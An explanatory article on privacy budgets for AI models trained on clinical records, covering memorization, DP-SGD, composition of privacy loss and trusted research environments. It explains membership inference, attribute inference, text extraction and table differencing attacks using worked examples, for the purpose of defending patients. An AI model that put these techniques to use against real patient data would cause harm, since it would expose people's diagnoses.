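# Privacy budgets for AI models trained on clinical records

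## Clinical records, the models trained on them, and what can leak

Hospitals, universities and software companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models on patients' medical records. The models predict who will fall ill, suggest diagnoses, and draft or summarize clinical notes. Their outputs can sometimes reveal facts about a patient whose records they were trained on, and the same records may be used to train many models over the years. A privacy budget is a limit, set in advance, on the total amount that all uses of a set of records may reveal about any one person. Researchers and the institutions that hold the records disagree over whether clinical AI needs such a limit or whether other safeguards are enough.

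### What a record holds

An electronic health record is the digital version of a patient's paper chart. *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, by US health officials, lists its usual contents as demographic data, past illnesses and operations, medications, immunizations, vital signs, test results, radiology images, clinicians' progress notes, and insurance and billing information. Some of this is structured, meaning it is stored in fixed fields as codes and numbers. A diagnosis is recorded as a code from the International Classification of Diseases, and a blood test as a value and a time. The rest is free text, in which clinicians write whatever they think the next reader needs to know.

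MIMIC-IV, a widely used research database, shows how much data clinical records can hold. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes 431,231 admissions of 180,733 patients to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The hospital can bill up to 39 diagnoses for a single stay. The database also includes laboratory values, medication orders, readings that intensive care staff chart at the bedside, radiology reports and discharge summaries. The paper plots one stay that begins with a cardiac arrest and continues through intensive care, an ordinary ward, an operation and a second spell in intensive care before the patient goes home, with entries at every stage.

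A patient's records also accumulate over the years. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) used 378,035 notes on 26,948 patients of small US family practices, or about 14 notes per patient. Fewer than 4% of the patients had only one visit. Clinicians often copy passages from one note to the next, so the same sentence about a patient may occur many times. This is a privacy risk because language models reproduce duplicated passages more readily than text that occurs once.

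### From record to model

Most of the models in dispute are neural networks, which use large sets of numbers called parameters to turn an input into a prediction. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps so that the predictions fit the training data better. Patients' records can enter this process at different points.

Training from scratch starts from random parameters, so everything the model learns comes from the records. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the Comet models, which the health records company Epic Systems trained this way with partners at Microsoft and Yale. The team turned the histories of 118 million patients into chronological sequences of coded events, 115 billion in all, and trained the models to predict the next event. Given one patient's history, Comet generates many possible futures, and the share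 that include a stroke, for example, is the patient's predicted risk of stroke.

Converting records into sequences discards some detail. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a much smaller model of the same type on MIMIC-IV. They replaced each laboratory value with one of ten bands, and exact times with the gaps between events. The median patient's history was 337 tokens (the units such a model reads) and the longest was 221,352, so some patients contribute hundreds of times as much material as others.

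Continued pretraining takes a language model already trained on general text and trains it further on medical text, again to predict what comes next. Ronaghi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model, this way on the family-practice notes. Me-LLaMA's developers used notes from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, to make a medical version of Llama 2.

Fine-tuning is narrower, because developers show the model examples of one task with the right answers. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned models to diagnose disease using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven health system. Researchers at a Swiss hospital fine-tuned the open model Mixtral 8×7B to write discharge notes in German, and it did better overall than larger models without that training, according to *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving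 Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*. Results like this explain why hospitals want to train models on their own patients' records.

### Three kinds of leak

A model trained on clinical records can learn general medical patterns, but it can also retain information specific to individual records, which researchers call memorization. The two can be hard to tell apart. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a 36-year-old who has tuberculosis. If the input mentions weight loss and a cough, a model that suggests tuberculosis is working as intended. If the input mentions only high blood pressure and knee pain, and the model suggests tuberculosis because this patient's record was in the training data, it has exposed the patient's diagnosis.

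The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, notes in *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI* that a few types of model, such as k-nearest neighbours, contain raw training examples by design. Neural networks do not, but they can still reveal that a person was in the training data, another fact about that person, or text from their record.

In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given person's data was present in its training set. The attack works because models tend to be slightly more confident about examples from their training data than about new ones. Suppose an employer obtains a copy of a job applicant's old chest X-ray and submits it to a hospital's online pneumonia detector. The detector returns a probability of 97%, while similar detectors from other hospitals return about 85%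 for the same image. The employer concludes that the applicant was once a patient at that hospital.

In attribute inference, the attacker already knows something about a patient and uses the model to learn more. Suppose a man knows that his neighbor is 41, had knee surgery in the spring and takes blood pressure medicine. He enters these facts into a model of coded events and asks it to continue the history. Far more of the continuations contain a code for alcohol dependence than they do for other women with the same history, because her own record contains it. The ICO calls this sort of attack model inversion and cites an early case in which attackers who knew some demographic facts about the patients in the training data could infer their genetic markers from a model that predicted the right dose of a blood thinner.

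A model trained on clinical notes leaks most directly when it repeats their text. For example, someone might type a patient's name and the date of his last appointment, and the model might continue with two sentences copied word for word from a psychiatrist's letter about the end of his marriage. But the number of copied words is a poor measure of the harm. Ronaghi and colleagues separate such passages from stock phrases like "Negative for chest pain, shortness of breath", which appear in thousands of notes and identify nobody. They also look for diagnoses that a model reveals in new wording, since a paraphrase can expose a patient as surely as a quotation.

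The risk also depends on what the attacker must already know. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-wrote the Tonekaboni paper, said in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that an attacker who needs the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests to extract anything already has much of the record and little reason to attack a model. The type of information matters too, because a leaked age does little harm compared with a leaked HIV diagnosis.

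### Why presence alone can be sensitive

The harm from a successful membership attack depends on whose records are in the training set. If the set covers a broad slice of the population, the employer in the X-ray example learns only that the applicant once visited a particular hospital, but if it covers only people with one disease, such as dementia or HIV (the ICO's examples), membership reveals a diagnosis. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) cites an existing model that predicts from routine blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so an attacker who establishes that a woman's blood results were included learns that she has cancer, without extracting any values from her record. Ronaghi and colleagues list discrimination by insurers and employers, and violence from people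 close to the patient, among the consequences of such disclosures.

Researchers usually score membership attacks by AUC, short for area under the curve. It is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person from the training data than to a randomly chosen person outside it. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect attack yields 1.0, so a higher AUC means a greater privacy risk. Developers also use AUC to measure diagnostic accuracy, where it is the probability that a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, and a higher value is better.

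An average can hide a few patients at high risk. If an attack has an AUC of 0.5 for 990 patients and 1.0 for another 10, the mean is 0.505, which looks like guessing. Knolle and colleagues found this kind of pattern when they audited risk patient by patient.

### Identifiers and quasi-identifiers

De-identification means removing or replacing names, dates and other listed identifiers in records. The Safe Harbor provision of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on the confidentiality of health information, lists 18 identifiers. For MIMIC-IV, Johnson and colleagues gave every patient and every hospital stay a random number and shifted each patient's dates by an amount particular to that patient. They ran two programs over the free text and replaced whatever either one flagged with three underscores. Since all of a patient's dates move together, the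 intervals between them stay the same. A researcher can still see that a patient came back after nine days, but someone who already knew about that interval could use it to help identify the patient's record.

Not every training set goes through this process. The family-practice notes that Ronaghi and colleagues used still identified the patients.

A quasi-identifier is a fact that does not name a person but can single one out when combined with others, such as age, area or diagnosis. A city may have thousands of women aged 84. A few hundred of them may have broken a hip last year, and perhaps one of those also has a rare blood disorder. A sequence of medical events can single out a patient in the same way. For each patient in one of their tests, Stibbe and colleagues took the shortest opening part of the coded history that no other patient in the training data shared. To identify a patient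 from a unique history, an attacker still has to match it to a named record elsewhere, which researchers call a linkage attack. Patients with unusual conditions are the easiest to pick out.

### Two meanings of repeated access

Repeated access to patients' data can mean repeated training, in which developers build many models from the same patients' records, or repeated questioning, in which users ask one finished model many questions.

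MIMIC-IV has since grown to 364,627 people and 546,028 hospitalizations, according to *M3*, a 2026 paper on querying clinical data in plain language. Research groups have repeatedly used it to train prediction models of many kinds. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested a model trained on it. Stibbe and colleagues trained two more, each on the same 228,508 patients. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 on random subsets of patients from the same hospital's emergency department. Someone who went there in 2014 may be in the training data for models in all three studies, and for others whose developers never coordinated with each other.

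Each additional model can give an attacker more evidence about whether a patient's records were used in training. Suppose a membership attack on one model reaches an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. If an attacker averaged the scores over 20 models, either all trained with the patient's records or all trained without them, the AUC would rise to about 0.71. This assumes that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, as Knolle and colleagues assume for their confidence scores. Models trained on overlapping data share some of their errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

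A generative model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and attackers can exploit this by asking repeatedly. Tonekaboni and colleagues drew hundreds of continuations from each prompt and flagged the prompt for closer inspection if more than 30% of them contained a sensitive diagnosis. Membership attacks may need far fewer queries. The one that Knolle and colleagues studied can succeed with a single question about the target patient. The ICO distinguishes attackers who can only query a model from those who have a full copy and can inspect its parameters. A provider that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for suspicious queries and cap their number, but it loses most of that control once it hands over a copy.

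Questions to a finished model can reveal only what its parameters already contain, however many questions there are, because the model no longer reads the records. Each new training run does read them, and the resulting model may retain something that no earlier model had. Some systems, however, look up patients' records while composing an answer, so every question to them involves the records themselves.

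### Four ways to limit the loss

Hospitals and researchers have four main approaches to choose from, and they can combine them.

Under a privacy budget, developers train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the result, and stop using the records once the combined privacy loss from all uses reaches a fixed total. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) describes trusted research environments, where approved researchers analyze the records inside a secure computing facility and staff check every result before it leaves. Developers can also test a model with simulated attacks before deciding whether to release it. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents a software package for these attacks. Another approach is to remove identifiers from the records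 before training begins.

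## The case for a privacy budget

Suppose a hospital releases only totals from its records. It reports that 412 people in its database carry the sickle cell trait and, in reply to another request, that 411 people not named Mr. X carry it. Each total covers hundreds of patients, but anyone who subtracts one from the other learns that Mr. X has the trait. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, use an attack of this kind to explain why a data holder cannot judge each release on its own. They also cite a more general mathematical result, that anyone who gets enough sufficiently accurate answers about a database can reconstruct almost all of its private data, whatever method of protection the holder uses.

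Advocates of a privacy budget start from this result. They argue that if every accurate use of the records reveals some private information, the holder should measure the privacy loss from each use, add up the losses and stop when the total reaches a set limit. Differential privacy provides a way to measure the loss. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it a relatively mature technology, and large companies and the Census Bureau already use it. Its advocates in medicine include Georgios Kaissis, Daniel Rueckert and Moritz Knolle, who together ran the patient-by-patient audit of medical models.

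### A bound on one person's influence

A hospital could train the same model twice, once on all its records and once without one woman's. If training involves random choices, each run could produce many different models, some more probable than others. Training is differentially private if these probabilities are almost the same in both cases, so that someone who examines the finished model cannot tell with confidence whether her records were included.

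The exact condition applies to any randomized procedure M, from a simple count to a full training run. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For example, S could be all the models that give this woman's X-ray a pneumonia probability above 95%. Leaving δ aside, including her records can make any result at most about a tenth more probable at ε = 0.1, and at most e (about 2.7) times as probable at ε = 1. D and D′ can trade places, so the same limits apply to leaving her records out. At ε = 0, no patient's records would have any influence, so the model could learn nothing from the data. Some developers let D and D′ differ by one record instead of one person, which gives weaker protection to patients with many records.

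The δ term allows the bound to fail, so a δ that is too large can make the guarantee meaningless. A procedure that publishes each patient's complete record with probability δ satisfies the definition even at ε = 0. With 118 million patients, the number whose records trained the Comet models, and a δ of one in a million, it would publish about 118 complete records. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, therefore advise a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

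Data holders usually meet the condition by adding random noise. A count of patients with HIV changes by at most 1 when one person joins or leaves the database, and researchers call this maximum change the count's sensitivity. If the hospital adds a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.2, a true count of 412 might come out as 409 or 416. A reader can still see roughly how common HIV is among the patients, but can no longer detect one person by subtracting one count from another.

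### What ε means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a patient's records were in the training data. Under a privacy budget of ε, anything he observes in the model is at most e^ε times as probable with her records as without them, so his odds can grow by at most that factor. At ε = 1, they can rise from 1 to 1 to at most 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%.

*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives a general formula for how confident an attacker can become that a record was in the training data. If the attacker initially assigns this a probability of λ, a privacy budget of ε limits the probability after the attack to λe^ε / (1 − λ + λe^ε). When λ is one half, the limit is 1/(1 + e^−ε). *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) also derives this value as the highest success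 rate of any membership attack when half of the candidates are in the training data.

Attackers often start from a lower belief. If a disease registry holds one in every hundred residents of a city, the sensible starting belief about a random resident is 1%. ε also limits the share of people in the training data whom an attacker can detect at a given false alarm rate, such as wrongly flagging 1% of the people outside the data. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) gives this limit as the smaller of e^ε × α and 1 − e^−ε(1 − α), where α is the false alarm rate. The table applies these formulas with δ = 0.

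| ε | Largest growth in the attacker's odds | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Most members he can detect with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55 times | 98% | 36% | 55% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1 or 2, an attacker can learn little about whether a particular person was in the data, but at ε = 8 the formula rules out almost nothing. These are upper limits on what an attacker can learn, and reaching them would require an attacker who knows every other record in the training set and a training procedure that leaks as much as the definition permits. Real attacks usually reveal less, and the two sides of the debate over large values of ε disagree about how reassuring that is.

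A data holder can also work backwards, as *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021) proposes, by deciding how certain an attacker may become and then calculating the largest ε that keeps within that limit. If a hospital will not let anyone go from an even guess to more than 90% certainty, ε must stay below 2.2. The calculation cannot determine whether 90% is the right ceiling, and *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, which Kaissis and Rueckert co-wrote, calls that choice a matter of policy.

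Membership in the training data is the easiest thing to extract from a model, because the answer is a single yes or no. To reconstruct a scan, an attacker must recover millions of values, so the same ε limits reconstruction much more tightly. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, calculated the highest possible success rate for an attacker who can tamper with the training settings and already has the target image to match against. At ε = 8, it was 0.04% for 1.3 million radiology images, 1.2% for 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, and 18% for only 131 liver scans. At ε = 1, the rate for the liver scans fell to 1.7%. Protection therefore depends on the size of the collection as well as ε, and a small hospital training on a rare condition gets less protection from the same budget.

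### How a model learns under the limit

A count can be protected by adding noise once, but a neural network is harder to protect because nobody can say precisely how much each of its final parameters depends on one patient. Abadi and colleagues point out that adding enough noise for the worst case after training would ruin the model. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, modifies stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training in small steps, to limit each example's influence during training.

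Suppose a hospital has 50,000 discharge letters, one per patient, and wants a model that predicts readmission. DP-SGD repeats the following steps.

1. The program draws a random batch. Each letter enters with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, so a batch has about 500 letters.
2. For each letter in the batch it computes a gradient, which is a list of the changes to the parameters that would make the model fit that letter better. Ordinary training needs only the average over the batch, and keeping 500 separate lists takes more memory and time.
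3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold, say 1, the program scales it down to 1. It divides a gradient of length 4 by four and leaves one of length 0.6 alone. A letter about a very unusual patient, which might otherwise pull hard on the model, now has no more influence than any other letter can have.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds noise to every entry of the sum, drawn from a bell curve whose standard deviation is the clipping threshold times a chosen noise scale. With a noise scale of 4 the standard deviation is 4. Then it divides by the batch size.
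5. It moves the parameters a small step in the direction of the noisy average, and an accounting program records the privacy loss of that step.

The model still learns because patients resemble one another. If heart failure raises the risk of readmission, hundreds of gradients in a batch point in a similar direction, and their sum stands out from the noise. A trait unique to one patient contributes a gradient of length 1 at most, which the noise hides. But training adds noise to the gradient for every parameter, and there may be millions of parameters, so a model trained this way often loses some accuracy.

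DP-SGD has to clip each letter's gradient before averaging. Developers also clip gradients to keep training stable, and for that purpose it is usually enough to clip the average. But if one extreme letter dominates the average, the clipped average would still carry that letter's details. Some popular accounts put the noise in the wrong place. TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) describes differential privacy as making small modifications to the training data. DP-SGD leaves the letters unaltered and modifies the gradients computed from them.

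In this example 10,000 steps would use each letter about 100 times. Abadi and colleagues calculated the total ε for these settings (a 1% sampling rate, a noise scale of 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵). The best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, and their own method, which they call the moments accountant, gave ε ≈ 1.26. The training run and the noise are the same in both cases. The second bound is tighter because the moments accountant uses the particular distribution of the noise, which the earlier theorem does not. Both guarantees depend on random sampling, which leaves any given letter out of about 99% of the batches. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes independent draws, while programs commonly shuffle the examples and cut them into batches for efficiency.

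The resulting bound holds against an attacker who knows the training procedure, has the finished parameters and may control all the other records in the training set.

### Adding up the cost of many models

When many models are trained on the same patients' records, the data holder needs a rule for how the privacy losses combine. Researchers call this composition. The simplest rule is to add the losses. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) states that k analyses that each satisfy ε-differential privacy together satisfy kε-differential privacy. If one model can multiply an attacker's odds by e^ε and a second can do the same, together they can multiply them by e^2ε.

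Addition is safe but usually overstates the total privacy loss, because it assumes that every model leaks as much as it can and that all the evidence points the same way. With random noise this hardly ever happens. Noise may make one model look slightly more like a model trained with the woman's records and the next one slightly less, so part of the evidence cancels. Bun and Steinke's zero-concentrated differential privacy accounts for this. It describes each use of the data by a number ρ (rho), which limits both the average privacy loss and how far the loss can stray from that average. For a single release with bell-curve noise, ρ equals the sensitivity squared divided by twice the variance of the noise. The HIV count above, with sensitivity 1 and a standard deviation of 3.2, has a ρ of about 0.05.

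The ρ values of successive uses simply add, and the holder converts the total into an ordinary ε for whatever δ it has chosen:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

Using the formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) with δ = 10⁻⁶, a model with ρ = 0.05 has an ε of about 1.7. Ten such models have a total ρ of 0.5, which gives an ε of about 5.8.

| Models trained on the same patients | Total ρ | Total ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ | Sum of the separate ε values |
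|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 17 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 68 |

The main term grows with the square root of the number of models, so the total ε for ten models is about 3.4 times that for one. But forty models still bring the total to a value that looks very weak in the earlier table. Even a second model can be too many: a holder who set a ceiling of ε = 2.2 could allow one model at ρ = 0.05 but not two, since two come to about 2.5.

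A hospital with a fixed privacy budget could still train more models by giving each a smaller share. Ten models at ρ = 0.005 each use as much of the budget as one at ρ = 0.05. For a simple noisy release, ρ is inversely proportional to the square of the noise, so each of the ten would need about 3.2 times as much noise as the single model. The hospital may train any number of models, but it must choose between a few accurate ones and many less accurate ones.

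The holder of the records does not have to plan all the models at the outset. Abadi and colleagues prove that their method of tracking privacy loss stays valid when each analysis depends on the published results of earlier ones. A developer in 2030 can therefore study a model from 2027 before designing a new one on the same records, provided that someone has logged how much of the privacy budget the earlier model used.

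Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues note in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) that DP-SGD, with its random batches, has no simple formula for ρ. Developers therefore compute its privacy loss numerically with accounting software. The formula for converting ρ to ε slightly overstates the privacy loss. For ten releases with bell-curve noise and a total ρ of 0.5, it gives ε ≈ 5.8, while an exact calculation gives 4.9.

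### What a single ε leaves out

Even an exact ε can badly misstate the risk when δ is not zero. In the example of ten models, the pair (ε = 5.8, δ = 10⁻⁶) taken alone would allow an attacker with a 1% false-alarm rate to detect up to 99.7% of the people in the training data. If all ten releases use Gaussian noise, the true maximum is about 9%. It is about 2% for one such release and about 37% for forty. The gap arises because the pair is only one point on a curve. It bounds the privacy loss outside a one-in-a-million event, and the formula for the attacker's detection rate uses that rare extreme as if it were typical.

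Gomez and colleagues found the same gap in DP-SGD. For one image classifier, an attacker who accepted a 10% false alarm rate could detect at most 61% of the training examples, but the published ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone would only have limited this to 99.95%. They also show that two values of ε are comparable only if δ is the same, since a procedure with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They recommend reporting a different number, μ, which fits DP-SGD almost perfectly. It is the distance between two bell curves when telling them apart is as hard as telling whether a person was in the data.

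Terada and colleagues keep the familiar scale by calculating which pure ε would put the same limit on an attacker at a stated rate of false alarms. The US Census Bureau's 2020 redistricting data carried an official ε of 19.61, which drew much criticism. They calculate that this is equivalent to a pure ε of 4.25 at 1% false alarms and 2.94 at 5%. The protection is much stronger than one would expect from 19.61, but an ε of 4.25 would still allow an attacker with 1% false alarms to detect up to about 70% of the people he was looking for. A hospital that publishes a budget should therefore state δ and the accounting method along with ε, or give the attacker's limits directly.

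### Using a finished model costs nothing more

Once a model has met the definition, nobody can weaken the guarantee without going back to the records. This property, called post-processing, follows from the definition. For any question a user asks, some possible models would give a particular answer and the rest would not, and the definition already limits how much one person's records can change the probability of getting a model from either group.

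A hospital that trained its readmission model with DP-SGD can therefore let doctors query it any number of times without weakening the privacy guarantee. The guarantee also holds if the hospital publishes the parameters, compresses the model to run on a phone or lets another company train it further on public text. Without differential privacy, each of these steps could give an attacker something new to exploit.

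The budget shrinks again only when a program reads the records, whether to train on next year's letters or to look up a patient while answering a question. Development also uses the budget. A team that trains twenty versions on the same patients and releases the best one has used the records twenty times. Because the choice of the best version depends on those records, the budget must also cover the discarded versions.

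### Why advocates prefer it to other safeguards

The main attraction of differential privacy for a holder of records is that its guarantee does not depend on what an attacker knows. Other safeguards rely on assumptions about attackers. Removing names from a dataset works only if nobody has a second dataset to match it with, and Dwork and Roth recall a governor of Massachusetts whose medical records were identified through a match with the public voter rolls. Testing a model against known attacks does not rule out a better attack being invented later. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result, and other datasets, faster computers and cleverer attacks do not alter those probabilities. This is particularly useful for medical records, since a diagnosis from 2026 may still be sensitive in 2060, and nobody can foresee what other data will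 be public by then.

The bound also covers each patient separately, including the unusual ones. Dwork and Roth object to the common defense that a method exposes "just a few" people, because the outliers may be the people to whom privacy matters most. Knolle and colleagues, whose audit had found such outliers, also trained models with differential privacy on electrocardiograms and on breast images. Attacks on individual patients weakened as ε shrank, and most patients stayed within the calculated limit. At ε = 1 a few exceeded it, because the limit was calculated per record and those patients had contributed several records.

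Kaissis and Rueckert's group notes that encrypted training keeps records secret during computation and federated learning keeps them inside each hospital, but both produce a model whose predictions can still leak information about those records. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* concludes that without differential privacy there is no formal barrier between the data and an attacker. Ziller and colleagues go further and call it negligent to train AI on sensitive data without any differential privacy, because even a very large budget stopped the realistic reconstruction attacks they tried. This argument is empirical and needs a separate defense, because a large ε gives up most of the protection against membership attacks that makes the mathematical guarantee attractive.

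Knolle told Physics World that few hospitals or clinics use differential privacy tools, though these offer a "mathematically provable upper bound" on each person's risk (*Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*). *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) found 74 studies that applied differential privacy to medical models. Many of them report that accuracy drops sharply when the privacy budget is strict, which probably explains much of hospitals' reluctance to use it.

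### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy does not hide facts about whole populations. Dwork (2011) illustrates this with Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. The study would have harmed her even if her data had not been in it. A clinical model can cause the same kind of harm. If it learns from thousands of patients that a certain combination of drugs nearly always means HIV, anyone who sees those drugs in a neighbor's bathroom can use the model to infer the diagnosis, even if the neighbor has never been to the hospital that trained it. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a breach of privacy, because the effect on a person is the same whether or not his own records were in the data. Patients may see it differently, and an accurate finding about a small group with a shared trait can harm its members.

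A model trained under this guarantee can also still output a patient's name. DP-SGD doesn't filter out names. It limits how much one person's records can change the probability of any output, and that probability may be above zero without those records. Suppose a model trained without Maria Lopez's letters has a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing a certain prompt with her name and the word "epilepsy", because both are common. At ε = 2, training on her letters could raise the chance to at most 7.4 in 100,000, plus δ. The model may also have learned her name from public web pages before the hospital obtained the model, and the hospital's budget covers only the training done afterwards.

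Facts that appear in several people's records get weaker protection. Maria's epilepsy may appear in her own letters and also, as family history, in those of her two sons and her sister. Bun and Steinke show that the loss for a group of k people grows with the square of k, so a model at ρ = 0.05 gives these four only the protection of a model at ρ = 0.8. Its ε is about 7.4 for the family, compared with 1.7 for one person. A hospital that treats whole families, or that trains on genetic conditions, would need a smaller ρ to give relatives as a group the protection that the published figure gives one person.

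The mathematical guarantee holds only if the program does what the proof assumes, including in its clipping and random draws. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) to help buyers examine such claims. Its example is a vendor who promises that its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database, which no value of ε above zero can guarantee.

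## The case for secure environments and checked outputs

A privacy budget limits what anyone can learn from a result. Operators of trusted research environments apply most of the protection earlier, by deciding who may work on the records, for what purpose and on which computers, and by checking each result before it leaves. They usually add no noise, so researchers get accurate answers.

Under an older arrangement, approved researchers downloaded records to their own computers, and the data holder lost control of them. In a trusted research environment, the records stay on a secure server and researchers log in to it. Kerasidou, Malone and colleagues note in *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* (2023) that some of these facilities have operated for almost 20 years.

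Operators of secure environments do not expect any one control to be reliable. Scottish data havens compare their controls to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others cover. *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 22 operators, most of them British, one of whom described a case where a control failed. Staff had given researchers a field that normally holds hospital names, but some entries were private addresses. The operator withdrew the data and supplied a corrected copy. Researchers had seen the addresses, but nothing had left the environment.

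None of the 22 operators had suffered an incident they had to report to the authorities. This is encouraging, though most people the interviewers approached did not take part, and an operator might not find out if a reader had recognized a patient in a published table.

### One project from application to release

Most environments organize their controls under the Five Safes, a framework that the UK's Office for National Statistics introduced in 2003. It divides the decision to grant access into five parts: safe projects, safe people, safe data, safe settings and safe outputs. Suppose a university team wants to find out which patients with diabetes are most likely to develop kidney failure, using the secure data environment of NHS England, the body that runs the health service in England.

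The team first submits its project to NHS England's Data Access Request Service, and an Advisory Group for Data, which includes doctors, academics and lay members, may comment on the application. In the meeting recorded in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2026), the group declined for the time being to support a Newcastle project that would use AI to study patients with several long-term conditions. The group had little concern about the model, because it appeared to be traditional machine learning and not a generative model. It wanted to know which organizations were legally responsible for the data and on what legal basis staff would select the patients. It also questioned a plan to send data by encrypted email and asked for safeguards on any use of the data beyond the project. The Newcastle team had applied in November 2025, and its funding was due to run out five days after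 the meeting.

Each researcher on the diabetes team must also complete training and gain authorization to use the data, and the team's institution signs a contract. Kerasidou and colleagues point out that a researcher who tries to re-identify patients risks fines and criminal penalties under the Data Protection Act 2018.

Staff then remove the fields the project doesn't need, replace patient numbers with codes and often shorten dates of birth to a month or a year. Many environments use different codes for each project, so two teams cannot easily join their extracts to build a fuller picture of a patient.

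The setting is the server where the team analyzes the records. The team can usually run standard statistical software there, but staff control what goes in and out. Companies that supply the computing power do not need to see the records.

After some months the team has a table and a chart for a journal article. It submits them for checking with an explanation of what they show, since NHS England lets nothing out, including computer code, without this step. Two expert staff at a trusted research environment typically check each output, according to DARE UK's *SACRO*. They look for small groups and for rows that describe one person, and at some environments they also look for hidden data, such as white text on a white page. If they approve the files, the team can download and publish them.

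### How two safe tables expose one person

The best-known rule in output checking sets a minimum number of people behind every figure in a table. Of the 22 operators interviewed, seven required at least 5 people, two required at least 10, and eight varied the minimum with the data and the study. UK LLC, which holds data from long-running British health studies, sets its minimum at 10 and applies the rule to zeros as well, according to its *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*. A zero can reveal a fact about a whole group. If a table shows 12 patients from one care home with hepatitis and none without, anyone who knows that a resident is in the table can infer that the resident has hepatitis.

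In an invented example with a minimum count of 10, a researcher wants to publish how many patients of a kidney clinic have HIV, split by sex, for ages 18 to 64. A year later, another team publishes a total for the same clinic and period but defines working age as 18 to 65.

| Patients of the clinic | With HIV | Without HIV | Total | Outcome at a minimum of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–64 | 3 | 114 | 117 | Refused |
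| Men aged 18–64 | 11 | 98 | 109 | Passes alone |
| Everyone aged 18–64 | 14 | 212 | 226 | Passes |
| Everyone aged 18–65 | 15 | 212 | 227 | Passes |
| Difference between the last two totals | 1 | 0 | 1 | Nobody checks it |

The checker refuses the first row because three women are too few. Hiding only the 3 would not be enough, because a reader could subtract the 11 men from the total of 14. So the researcher drops the split by sex and releases only the total for ages 18 to 64, where every number is well above 10.

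The second team's total also passes. But subtracting one total from the other, as with Mr. X and the sickle cell trait, shows that the clinic has exactly one patient aged 65, who has HIV. A reader who knows that a 65-year-old colleague goes there for dialysis can infer that the colleague has HIV. Checkers call this differencing. To catch it, whoever checks the second total has to know about the first and compare the two.

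Checkers treat some other results as safe in almost every case. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, describe two groups of statistics: "unsafe" ones, such as tables of counts, percentiles and survival curves, which staff must examine each time, and "safe" ones, which need little more than an administrative check. Regression coefficients, which measure how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome, belong to the safe group. Adding one patient to the data changes every coefficient a little, so a reader cannot recover that patient's record simply by subtracting one set of coefficients from another.

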